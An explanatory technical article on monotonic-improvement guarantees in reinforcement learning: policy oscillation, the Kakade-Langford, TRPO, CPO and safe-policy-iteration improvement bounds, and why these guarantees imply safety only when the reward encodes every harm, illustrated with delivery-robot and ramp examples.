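# Monotonic-improvement guarantees in reinforcement learning and their reliance on safety being encoded in the reward

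## The promise that no update makes things worse

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical score after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores in future. Some reinforcement learning algorithms carry a mathematical guarantee called monotonic improvement, which means that no adjustment lowers the total score the agent can expect to collect.

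Researchers have also used this guarantee as a safety guarantee. If an agent starts out safe, and dangerous behaviour always scores worse than its starting behaviour, then it never becomes dangerous as long as its expected score never falls. The algorithm keeps the expected score from falling, but the argument also depends on whoever designs the score to make dangerous behaviour score worse.

### States, policies and returns

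A reinforcement-learning problem divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. For a robot that carries parcels around an office building, the state might include its position, load and battery level. The actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 otherwise. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard formal model, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor (explained below). The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities or the reward function at first, and learns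 about both by acting.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It is usually random, and π(a|s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. Randomness lets the agent try actions whose consequences it has not yet seen.

The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that the policy earns:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps late counts for about 35% of its full value, and an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Papini (2020), in his doctoral thesis *Safe Policy Optimization*, also describes γ another way, in which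 every reward counts in full but each run ends after any given step with probability 1 − γ. He points out that γ is part of the goal itself, although practitioners often treat it as a setting to tune. Changing γ therefore changes the task, and a lower γ makes the task more short-sighted.

Because J is an average, a policy with a high return can still have terrible individual runs, and a guarantee about J does not rule them out.

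Comparing policies in finer detail requires three more quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the return from following the policy from that state onwards. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If two actions have action values of 10 and 6 and the policy picks each half the time, the state has value 8 and the advantages are +2 and −2. The average advantage over the policy's own choices is always zero. Each advantage is calculated as if the agent returns to the old policy after one action, so when a policy changes in many states at once, the old advantages are only an approximate guide to the new policy's return.

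Learning produces a sequence of policies, π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, each an update of the one before. Policy-gradient methods, which Papini studies, adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of trials, estimates which direction of change in the parameters would raise the return, and takes a step in that direction. The data come from the agent's own behaviour, so each policy has to act before the algorithm can compute the next one.

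### Policy oscillation

When training happens in a simulator, only the last policy matters, because a simulated robot arm that drops ten thousand cups wastes only computing time. But many machines have no reliable simulator, so at least the final part of the learning has to happen on the machine itself. Each intermediate policy then controls a real robot for an afternoon, or decides how a real bank invests its money.

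In *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022) observe that the performance of most reinforcement-learning algorithms goes up and down during training, so intermediate policies may fall below a threshold that the final policy meets. They call this problem policy oscillation. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) uses the term similarly, for updated policies that perform worse than before, and lists the main causes as aggressive updates, errors in sampling and updating, and a restricted set of available policies.

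The promise has an older and narrower meaning in policy iteration. This procedure estimates the action values of the current policy, makes a greedy update that switches the policy in every state to the action with the highest estimate, and repeats. If the values are exact and there are finitely many states and actions, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last, and the process reaches an optimal policy. Large problems require approximate values, however, and the procedure can then cycle forever.

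Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, presents what is probably the simplest case. An agent meets two junctions in a row and cannot tell them apart. It earns a reward only if it turns left at the first and right at the second. If the current policy is "left", with an occasional random right turn for exploration, the agent usually reaches the second junction and earns the reward whenever it happens to turn right there. The estimated value of turning right is therefore higher, and the greedy update switches the policy to "right" at both junctions. Now the agent earns nothing except in the rare runs where it turns left at the first junction by chance and then follows its policy at the second. These runs raise the estimated value of turning left above that of turning right, and the policy switches back. Without the random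 turns, neither policy earns anything, while an agent that tossed a coin at each junction would earn the reward in a quarter of its runs.

Wagner attributes the oscillation to overshooting. He shows that a greedy update is the limit of a gradient step as its size grows without bound. A modest step from "left" towards "right" would have produced a mixture of the two, and a series of such steps would have settled on a mixture. In this example the agent oscillates because it cannot distinguish the junctions, but a crude approximation of the values is enough to cause the same problem. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes a case with one left-or-right decision. Under the "left" policy, the best available estimate of the values gives 1 to going right and 0 to going left. Under the "right" policy, the estimate favours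 going left, so the learner alternates between the two policies indefinitely.

Cycles like these can be harmful because, according to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), nothing guarantees that every policy in them is good, and often nobody can check how the policies compare with the best one. The same survey describes a variant, chattering, in which the numbers that encode the value estimates converge while the policy keeps switching, so an engineer who watched only those numbers would wrongly conclude that learning had finished.

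Evidence is mixed on how much of the trouble in practice comes from cycling. The standard example used to be Tetris, where one greedy method improved very fast and then degraded severely. Typical scores for this family of methods stayed around 5,000 points, while an unrelated search method reached 300,000 to 900,000 with the same description of the board. Wagner's experiments pointed to numerical instability, not primarily cycling, as the explanation. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that the greedy policy changes rapidly during deep reinforcement learning, and that it changes more in networks with more or wider layers, which counts against crude approximation as the explanation.

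Policy oscillation is meant here in the broad sense that a later policy has a lower return than an earlier one, because a drop in return matters more for safety than its cause. Gradient methods avoid the unbounded step of a greedy update, but they can also lower the return. They follow a noisy estimate of the gradient, and even the exact gradient reliably improves the return only over a short distance.

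### From a rising return to safe behaviour

A learning algorithm has the property of monotonic improvement if

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

The inequality permits equality, so an algorithm that never changed its policy would satisfy it without making any progress. The guarantee is still stricter than requiring a good average over training, which would allow a large gain on one day to offset a large loss on another. Papini's thesis gives this as a reason to prefer the guarantee where a large loss is intolerable. Kakade and Langford published the first guarantee of this kind in 2002, using a bound that subtracts a penalty for the size of the policy change from the estimated gain. When the algorithm has to estimate returns from a limited number of trials, the inequality can hold only with high probability.

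Papini and colleagues connect this definition to safety only by assuming that the reward encodes all damage, whatever form it takes, such as lost money, broken equipment or injured people. If this holds, a low return indicates dangerous behaviour, and a threshold on the return works as a threshold on safety. Their introduction concludes that if the initial policy is safe, all the later ones are safe too. The full argument has three premises.

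1. Safe start: the first policy, π₀, is safe.
2. No worsening: J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) for every update k.
3. Danger lowers the return: every policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π₀) is safe.

By induction, J(πₖ) ≥ J(π₀) for every k. The two sides are equal for k = 0. If the inequality holds for some k, then the no-worsening premise gives J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) ≥ J(π₀), so it also holds for k + 1. Since no policy has a lower return than the first, the premise that danger lowers the return implies that every policy in the sequence is safe.

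The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about a premise. The premise that π₀ is safe is formally redundant, because π₀ has a return at least equal to its own and so is already covered by the premise about danger. Stating it separately is still useful because engineers establish it differently from the premise about danger, for instance by starting from a controller that has run for years. It also makes clear that if π₀ is dangerous, no choice of reward can make the premise about danger true.

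The no-worsening guarantee is a property of the algorithm, and proving it does not require knowing what the reward stands for. The proof that Papini and colleagues give for their algorithm uses only one piece of prior knowledge about the task, an upper limit on the size of the reward. The theorem therefore holds whether or not the reward penalises collisions, as long as its size stays within the limit.

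The premise that danger lowers the return requires every dangerous policy to have a return strictly below that of the first policy. Whether this holds depends on the reward function, the set of possible policies and the line between safe and dangerous ones, but not on step sizes, batches of data or updates. If the reward leaves out a harm, refining the algorithm cannot make the premise true. An engineer can make the premise easier to satisfy by shrinking the set of possible policies, because the reward does not have to penalise dangerous behaviours that the agent's design makes impossible from the outset. The argument needs the premise only for policies that the algorithm will actually produce, but nobody knows in advance which ones those are.

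The 2022 paper presents the assumption as a design goal. In a safety-critical application, one could design the reward so that every policy with a higher return than a trusted policy is safe. Papini is more guarded in the thesis, where he concedes that the assumption "may be too strong for most real-world applications". He adopts it to separate the problem of defining safe behaviour from the problem of preserving it during learning, and he works on the second. The user is responsible for encoding the safety requirements, and Papini presents his methods as a complement to other safety measures, not a substitute for them. On this reading, the guarantee depends on a condition that the mathematics does not establish.

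### Three other meanings of "safe"

The word "safe" covers several requirements in reinforcement learning, and a method that meets one of them may fail the others.

Engineers often need only the final policy, deployed after training, to be safe. In that case, as Papini and colleagues remark, ordinary reward maximisation is enough if the reward encodes danger, and monotonic improvement adds nothing. The difficulty is keeping the policy safe when it is transferred from the simulator to the real world.

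A more demanding requirement is that the agent's return never fall below that of a baseline, a trusted existing policy such as the controller the agent is to replace. If the baseline has a return of 10, successive policies with returns 10, 14, 11 and 15 satisfy this requirement but violate monotonic improvement, since the return drops from 14 to 11. Monotonic improvement that starts from the baseline always satisfies the baseline requirement. The induction above uses only J(πₖ) ≥ J(π₀), so a method that never fell below its starting point would support the same conclusion about safety. Monotonic improvement also preserves the gains made so far, and it compares each new policy with its immediate predecessor, from which the algorithm has just collected data.

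What Papini and colleagues call the milestone constraint falls between these two requirements. The return must never fall below a fixed fraction λ of the best return so far. With λ = 0.9, an agent that had reached 14 could drop to 12.6 but no lower. Setting λ = 1 recovers monotonic improvement. Lower values permit some oscillation but can let the agent learn considerably faster.

The last meaning concerns harm, which designers can measure by a cost, a signal separate from the reward. They then require a policy's expected cost to stay under a fixed limit. Papini's example is a cap on a robot's power consumption. The returns 10, 14, 11 and 15 do not show whether the robot respected the cap. A policy's return and cost can rise together, and monotonic improvement alone does not prevent this.

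### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example lets us check each of these claims with simple arithmetic. On each run, a delivery robot makes one choice, between going through the corridor and going through the lobby. The corridor is slow and empty. The lobby is faster, which makes the delivery worth more, but the robot sometimes collides with people crossing it.

| Route | Delivery value | Probability of a collision |
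|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Lobby | 2 | 0.1 |
| Express route (only in some versions) | 5 | 0.15 |

The express route belongs to a variant of the example. Unless the text names it, the robot's only routes are the corridor and the lobby.

The robot chooses between the corridor and the lobby, so its policy is a single number p, the probability that it takes the lobby. The robot learns by changing p between batches of deliveries. Each delivery involves one decision and one reward, so discounting has no effect, and the return is the average reward per delivery.

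The stated reward, meaning the reward function that the training algorithm receives, is the delivery value minus a penalty w for each collision, where the designers choose w. Their intended objective is what they care about, whether or not the stated reward captures it. It includes a limit on harm, which is a collision rate of at most 0.02, or an average of no more than two collisions per hundred deliveries. A policy is safe for this robot if it keeps to that limit, though the robot may still collide with someone on a particular day.

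The stated reward does not include the 0.02 limit. The training algorithm receives delivery values and penalties, so the designers' limit can influence what the robot learns only through their choice of w. In this building, the premise that danger lowers the return amounts to the claim that the chosen w ensures every p with a return at least as high as the first policy's keeps the collision rate at or below 0.02.

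## How the improvement bound works

The delivery robot makes one decision per run, so anyone who knows the value of each route can check whether an update would lower its return. This is harder to check for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a row, because acting differently in one state changes which states it reaches later, and the old policy's data may contain little about those states. The improvement bound avoids this problem by setting a lower limit on the gain from an update, which the algorithm can compute from the old policy's behaviour alone. If the algorithm makes only updates for which this limit is zero or higher, the no-worsening premise holds. The derivation assumes that the algorithm knows the old policy's advantages exactly, but estimating them from a limited number of trials adds error.

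### An exact formula for the gain

Write π for the old policy, π′ for the new one and A(s, a) for the advantages of the old policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the gain from switching policies is

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), where s comes from d′ and a from π′

This formula is the performance difference identity, where d′ is the discounted state distribution of the new policy. If a run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, then d′(s) is the probability that the agent takes its last action in state s. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the gain equals the average length of a run times the average advantage per step.

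The proof follows one run of the new policy through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The advantage of the action at step t equals, on average, its reward plus γV(sₜ₊₁) minus V(sₜ). When these advantages are discounted and added up, the γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and every later value cancels in the same way. This leaves the run's discounted reward minus V(s₀). The average of this over all runs is J(π′) − J(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states.

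If the new policy's choices have an average advantage of zero or more in every state, the gain cannot be negative, whichever states the agent visits. Exact policy iteration meets this condition, so it never makes the policy worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that with approximate values, some states will typically have a negative average advantage. The gain then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which nobody knows before running it.

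### The surrogate objective and its error

The way out is to replace the new policy's states with the old policy's. The surrogate objective is

L(π′) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), where s comes from d and a from π′

and d is the discounted state distribution of the old policy. The algorithm has already run the old policy, so it has data from d. (Schulman and colleagues add J(π) to this expression, which does not affect which policy maximises it.) For very small changes of policy, L and the true gain agree: both are zero at the old policy and both have the same slope there. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises the return, but the slope alone does not indicate how small the step must be.

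A small example shows how the two can differ. A robot climbs two ramps in sequence, each either slowly, for a reward of 0, or fast, for a reward of 1. A fast climb also heats the motor, and climbing the second ramp fast with a hot motor burns it out, for a reward of −10. The example has only two steps, so it needs no discounting.

The old policy always climbs slowly. Its motor is never hot at the second ramp, and in every state that it visits, climbing fast has an advantage of +1. Suppose the new policy climbs each ramp fast with probability α, whether or not the motor is hot. The surrogate predicts a gain of α from each ramp, or 2α in total. The true gain is

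α + (1 − α)·α·1 + α·α·(−10) = 2α − 11α²

The error, 11α², is quadratic in the size of the change because the robot has to depart from its old behaviour twice to cause damage, once to heat the motor and once more to burn it out. At α = 0.1 the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.2 and the robot gains 0.09, but at α = 0.5 the surrogate predicts a gain of 1 and the robot loses 1.75. The true gain is positive only up to α ≈ 0.18. Data from the old policy could not have shown this, because they contain no run with a hot motor.

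Each bound below subtracts from the surrogate a penalty large enough to cover the worst error of this kind.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford derived such a penalty for their algorithm, conservative policy iteration. It chooses a target policy, usually one that is roughly greedy with respect to the old policy's action values, and moves only part of the way towards it. In every state, the new policy follows the target with probability α and the old policy with probability 1 − α.

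The agent behaves as though it tossed a biased coin at every step. Until the coin first picks the target, the agent visits exactly the states that the old policy would have visited, and the surrogate is correct. By step t, the coin has picked the target at least once with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. In those runs the agent may be anywhere. Let ε be the largest average advantage, ignoring its sign, that the target's choices have in any state. The new policy follows the target only a fraction α of the time, so its own average advantage lies between −αε and +αε, and confusing one state with another costs at most 2αε. Multiplying the two factors at each step, discounting and summing gives

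J(π′) − J(π) ≥ α𝔸/(1 − γ) − 2α²γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]

where 𝔸, the policy advantage, is the average advantage of the target's choices over the states that the old policy visits. One factor of α in the penalty comes from an earlier departure from the old policy, and the other from a departure now.

The same reasoning applies to the ramps. The target is "always fast", ε is 10, and a departure on the first ramp has probability α, so the surrogate's error is at most 2 · 10 · α · α = 20α². The guaranteed gain, 2α − 20α², is positive for positive α below 0.1. The true limit is 0.18, so the bound is conservative but correct. Kakade and Langford report that their bound is exact for every α in a two-state problem, so no formula using only these quantities can give a better bound.

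It is enough for 𝔸 to be positive, which means that the target does better than the old policy on average across the states the old policy visits, though not necessarily in every state. A greedy update corresponds to α = 1, where the penalty can outweigh any gain. This overshooting causes policy oscillation.

Kakade and Langford also worked out how far to move the policy toward the target. They multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that returns lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R. In these units, the step α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) maximises a simplified version of the bound and guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the new policy follows the target on one step in 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the algorithm continues only while the policy advantage exceeds a threshold x, each update adds at least x²/(8R)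 to the return. The return cannot exceed R, so the algorithm must stop within 8R²/x² updates.

Anyone who uses this result for safety needs to check which return it covers. Kakade and Langford start the agent's training runs from a restart distribution, a spread of starting states chosen so that the agent sees unlikely states more often. Each update improves the return from those starting states. Kakade and Langford conclude that J, the return from the real starting states, cannot in general also improve at every update. The bound holds for any starting distribution, so an engineer can protect J by training from the real one, but the agent may then learn little about the rarely visited states that a much better policy would pass through.

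### Safe policy iteration

The step of one in 400 is so small partly because conservative policy iteration allows for a target policy that differs completely from the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) introduced algorithms that measure the actual difference, maximise the resulting lower bound on improvement and stop when no policy offers a guaranteed improvement. A 2021 paper of the same name by Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues extended this work and tightened the bound.

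Their measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the old policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the new one with 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Write D(s) for the distance between the two policies' choices in state s, and D̄ for its average over the states that the old policy visits. (Metelli and colleagues use the summed difference without halving it, so their formulas look different by factors of 2.)

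The derivation has two steps. The distance between the state distributions d and d′ is at most γD̄/(1 − γ), because each different choice of action can redirect the rest of the run. The surrogate's error is then at most this distance times the span of the average advantage, meaning the gap between its highest and lowest values across states, times the usual 1/(1 − γ):

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − γ · span · D̄/(1 − γ)²

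The span is the right quantity because the error comes from visiting the wrong states. If the new policy's choices had the same average advantage everywhere, it would not matter which states the agent visited, and the penalty would be zero.

The guaranteed gain is never smaller than that of conservative policy iteration. The two are equal in the worst case, where the target policy differs completely from the old policy and the advantages spread as widely as the rewards allow. If the target differs from the old policy by an average distance of 0.1 instead of 1 and the span of the advantages stays the same, both the best step and the guaranteed gain become ten times larger, as long as the step has not reached α = 1.

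Being able to take a full step (α = 1) matters near the end of learning. Conservative policy iteration always takes a partial step, so it approaches the best policy but never reaches it. Metelli and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration reaches the best policy after a finite number of updates, provided that this policy is unique and every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. They also describe variants that use a separate step size for each state and leave the policy unchanged in states where the target policy has no positive advantage.

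Taking cautious, partial steps slows convergence. Metelli and colleagues prove a general bound for both algorithms on the distance to the best return, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/N after N updates, while the bound for ordinary policy iteration shrinks exponentially. They don't find this surprising, since an algorithm with the exact greedy policy can safely take the full step. Partial steps are worthwhile when the greedy policy is only approximate.

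### Extending the bound to any two policies

An algorithm that mixes policies has to store every target it has used, or fit a new policy to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues call the class of mixtures unwieldy and restrictive in practice. Changing a neural network's weights generally doesn't produce a mixture of two earlier networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) says that conservative and safe policy iteration still lack versions that keep the guarantee at every step with function approximators such as neural networks. The bound in safe policy iteration applies to any pair of policies, but the method uses it mainly to choose mixing weights. Schulman and colleagues based their method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), on the general case.

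Their proof replaces the coin with a coupling. Both policies run on the same random numbers, arranged so that they pick the same action as often as possible. In state s they then disagree with probability exactly D(s). Let D be the largest D(s) over all states. Up to the first disagreement, both policies are in the same state and the surrogate is correct. The probability that they have disagreed by step t is at most 1 − (1 − D)ᵗ. The rest of the argument is the same as for conservative policy iteration, with one difference in the size of the advantages.

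Since the old policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero, the new policy's average advantage in a state comes entirely from the occasions when the two disagree. Each disagreement swaps one action for another, and if no advantage is larger than ε in either direction, the swap changes the advantage by at most 2ε. The new policy's average advantage is thus at most 2Dε. Confusing one state with another costs at most twice that, or 4Dε, and summing over steps as before gives a penalty of 4D²γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − D))]. Schulman and colleagues round this up to a simpler expression:

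J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγD²/(1 − γ)²

They also give a version with the KL divergence, another measure of how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the largest KL divergence in any state can replace D². The square is also never larger than half the KL divergence. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) uses this sharper relation to lower the constant in the KL version from 4 to 2.

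### Average distance, and why the constants differ

The largest distance over all states is an awkward quantity, because one unusual state can determine it. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that penalises the average distance instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, then gave the form that later work mostly cites:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 2γεD̄/(1 − γ)²

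Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. Although D̄ is not squared, the penalty is still quadratic for small policy changes because ε also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. The theorem also limits how much a separately measured cost can rise.

The average form can make a large practical difference. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the largest advantage of any action is 1. In every state but one, the new policy is at distance 0.01 from the old one and its choices have the same positive average advantage, ε. In the exceptional state, where the old policy spends 0.1% of its time, two actions are equally good; the old policy always takes one and the new policy always takes the other. This change is harmless, but it sets D to 1, and the penalty in the bound of Schulman and colleagues becomes 360, although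 no return can exceed 10. The bound is then vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to rule out any possible outcome. The average distance is only about 0.011, so the penalty of Achiam and colleagues is only a fifth of the surrogate gain.

The table lists the penalties in a shared notation and shows the conservative policy iteration bound in the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give.

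| Source | Advantage term ε | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Largest average advantage of the target policy in any state | Mixing weight α | 2γεα²/(1 − γ)² |
| Schulman and colleagues | Largest advantage of any single action | Largest distance D | 4γεD²/(1 − γ)² |
| Achiam and colleagues | Largest average advantage of the new policy in any state | Average distance D̄ | 2γεD̄/(1 − γ)² |
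| Metelli and colleagues | Highest minus lowest average advantage of the new policy | Average distance D̄ | γεD̄/(1 − γ)² |

The constants 1, 2 and 4 are consistent because ε does not mean the same thing in every row. The other bounds follow from that of Achiam and colleagues by a few substitutions. For a mixture, the new policy's average advantage in each state is α times the target's, and the average distance is at most α, which gives the 2 and the α² in Kakade and Langford's bound. For an arbitrary new policy, the average advantage is at most 2D times the largest advantage of any action, and the average distance is at most D, which gives the 4 and the D² in the bound of Schulman and colleagues. The gap between the highest and lowest values of a quantity is at most twice its largest absolute value, so the penalty of Metelli and colleagues is never larger than that of Achiam and colleagues.

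Some restatements mix these conventions. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute to the 2015 and 2017 papers a bound that combines the constant 2 with the largest squared distance D² and the largest advantage of any single action. Neither paper implies this bound, and it fails in a simple case. An agent picks one of two rooms at random and stays there, and at every later step it picks at random between winning 1 and losing 1. The new policy raises the probabilities of choosing the second room, winning in the first room and losing in the second by 0.1 each. The surrogate gain is zero because the old policy visits the rooms equally often, but with γ = 0.25 the return falls by 0.0133. The bound allows a fall of at most 0.0089 with the constant 2, and 0.0178 with the constant 4. The constant 2 would be correct if ε were the gap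 between the largest and smallest advantage within a state.

### Why maximising the bound prevents a loss

Write M(π′) for the surrogate minus any of these penalties. At the old policy itself, the surrogate is zero, and so is the penalty, because the distance is zero. Hence M(π) = 0. If the algorithm picks the policy that maximises M, then

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ M(π′) ≥ M(π) = 0

The old policy is always among the candidates and has an M of zero, so the maximum cannot be negative. If every other candidate has a negative M, the algorithm keeps the old policy and performance stays the same. The algorithm does not need to find the true maximum, since any policy with M(π′) ≥ 0 will do. Schulman and colleagues classify the procedure as a minorisation-maximisation algorithm, which repeatedly maximises a function that lies below the true objective and equals it at the current point.

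The argument also shows why the penalty has to be quadratic. If some target policy has a positive policy advantage, a small step of size α towards it raises the surrogate in proportion to α and the penalty only in proportion to α². For a small enough α, the increase in the surrogate exceeds the penalty, so M is positive. With exact advantages and no restriction on the available policies, the algorithm therefore stops only when no policy has a positive policy advantage.

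A penalty that shrinks only in proportion to the size of the policy update can fail to guarantee any improvement. Sun and colleagues propose a bound that does not use a distance between policies. They multiply the relative change in each action's probability by the action's advantage and let δ be the largest absolute value of the product. Their penalty is at least 2γδ/(1 − γ), but the surrogate gain cannot exceed δ/(1 − γ), so the bound is never positive when γ is 0.5 or more. Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99, well above that threshold, in their robot experiments. Sun and colleagues' bound still limits how much a bad update can reduce performance, but this is a weaker guarantee than monotonic improvement.

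### How far one update can move

How large a change can these bounds support? In the form given by Schulman and colleagues, the surrogate gain is at most 2Dε/(1 − γ), since the new policy's average advantage is at most 2Dε in every state. The guaranteed gain can therefore be positive only if

2Dε/(1 − γ) > 4εγD²/(1 − γ)²

Dividing both sides by 2Dε/(1 − γ) leaves 1 > 2γD/(1 − γ), which means

D < (1 − γ)/(2γ)

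| γ | Average run length, 1/(1 − γ) | D must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0051 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.0005 |

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It assumes the most favourable surrogate, in which the new policy shifts probability from the worst action to the best in every state. Even then, the guaranteed gain is largest when D is half the limit, where it equals ε/(4γ). A typical surrogate is less favourable and requires an even smaller step.

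Under the coupling, if the two policies disagree on a fraction D of steps and a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, they disagree D/(1 − γ) times per run. The limit keeps this number below 1/(2γ), or roughly one half, so the policies can disagree about once in every two runs, however long the runs are. If a task is ten times as long, the fraction of steps on which they can disagree is about ten times smaller.

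In short-sighted tasks, where γ is 1/3 or less, the limit on D has no effect because it is at least 1, the largest value D can take. At γ = 0.9, the limit rules out every greedy update that changes a deterministic policy, because switching actions with certainty in even one state makes D equal to 1.

The theorem can't guarantee improvement when D exceeds the limit, but larger updates may well raise the return. The limit is strict partly because of rounding. If the penalty keeps the factor 1 − γ(1 − D) from the proof of Schulman and colleagues, the same calculation gives D < (1 − γ)/γ, which is twice as large. The average form of Achiam and colleagues gives (1 − γ)/(2γ) again, but this limit applies to D̄, so a large change in a rarely visited state no longer uses up the whole allowance. These refinements don't change how the limit depends on the length of the task. Schulman and colleagues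 found that the penalty from their theorem would make the steps very small in practice, and TRPO replaces it with a looser cap on the average KL divergence.

Training a language model is an extreme case because the policy picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually receives a single reward for the whole response. There is usually no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the penalties above divide by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for responses of at most T tokens, with a penalty of 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTD, so the guaranteed gain can be positive only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For a response of 1,000 tokens, the new model can therefore shift at most about 0.1% of its probability at any token. Qi and colleagues also give a version that sums the average distance over the tokens of a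 response and has a penalty of 4ξ times that sum. They recommend it as tighter for long responses, and it does limit the possible loss more closely. However, the surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so this version can never guarantee an improvement.

### What the proof assumes about the reward

The reward function enters the derivation through the performance difference identity and the penalty. In the identity, the values cancel for any reward function. The penalty requires ε to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and R, no advantage exceeds R/(1 − γ). The limit on D does not depend on the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the surrogate and the penalty by ten and leaves the permitted distance unchanged.

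The theorem therefore holds for any bounded reward, as the delivery robot example shows. With one decision per run, no update can change which states the robot visits, so the surrogate is exact and the penalty is zero. If the designers set the collision penalty w to 0, a delivery through the corridor earns 1 and one through the lobby earns 2. The theorem then guarantees that switching from "always corridor" to "always lobby" raises the return. The switch also raises the collision rate from 0 to 0.1, five times the designers' limit. If they set w to 20, a delivery through the lobby earns 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 0 on average, and the theorem guarantees that switching from "always lobby" to "always corridor" raises the return. Both guarantees are correct, and the proof gives no reason to choose one value of w over the other.

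## Keeping the guarantee when performance is estimated from samples

The improvement bounds use the old policy's exact advantages. A real algorithm estimates them from a limited number of trials, and a lucky batch can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot set the collision penalty w to 20, so that a delivery through the lobby earns 0 on average and one through the corridor earns 1. If the robot tries the lobby 20 times, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it hits nobody. The lobby then appears to earn 2, and an algorithm that relies on this average will shift towards the lobby and lower the expected return. After 100 trips through the lobby, the chance that it looks better than the corridor is about 2%. More trips can reduce this chance further, but not to zero.

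The no-worsening premise can therefore hold only with high probability. The user picks a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no update lowers the return. This probability is over the data the algorithm happens to collect, so with δ = 0.05, an update lowers the return in at most one training run in twenty. The 5% is not the share of deliveries that go wrong, and it does not limit how far the return can fall in an unlucky run.

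Kakade and Langford analysed how many trials conservative policy iteration needs, but only up to an unspecified constant. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested the algorithm on a grid of 16 squares in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. It needed more than the 1,400 trials their plots covered to change the policy once.

### Limiting the curvature of the return

Papini and colleagues designed Safe Policy Gradient to be practical enough to run while keeping the guarantee. Like other policy-gradient methods, it moves the policy parameters, θ, along an estimate of the gradient of the expected return, ∇J(θ). The gradient may change during a step, but a limit on how fast it can change also limits how far the return can fall below what the starting gradient predicts.

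To obtain this limit, Papini and colleagues restrict the policies to a family that they call smoothing policies. Its definition uses the score, which is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to θ and measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the probability of an action. A family of policies is smoothing if three constants limit the following averages over actions, in every state and for every θ:

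- ξ₁ limits the length of the score;
- ξ₂ limits its squared length;
- ξ₃ limits the size of the matrix of second derivatives of log π(a|s).

The environment can be abrupt, as at the edge of a staircase. A stochastic policy whose probabilities change gradually averages over both sides of the edge, so its expected return also changes gradually.

Two common kinds of policy, Gaussian and softmax, qualify. A Gaussian policy draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on features of the state and whose standard deviation σ is fixed. If no feature vector is longer than M, then ξ₁ = 2M/(σ√(2π)) and ξ₂ = ξ₃ = M²/σ². A softmax policy, which chooses among finitely many actions, has similar constants. In both cases, less random policies have larger constants.

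If no reward exceeds R in size, the slope of the return changes by at most L times the distance moved, where

L = R/(1 − γ)² · [2γξ₁²/(1 − γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃]

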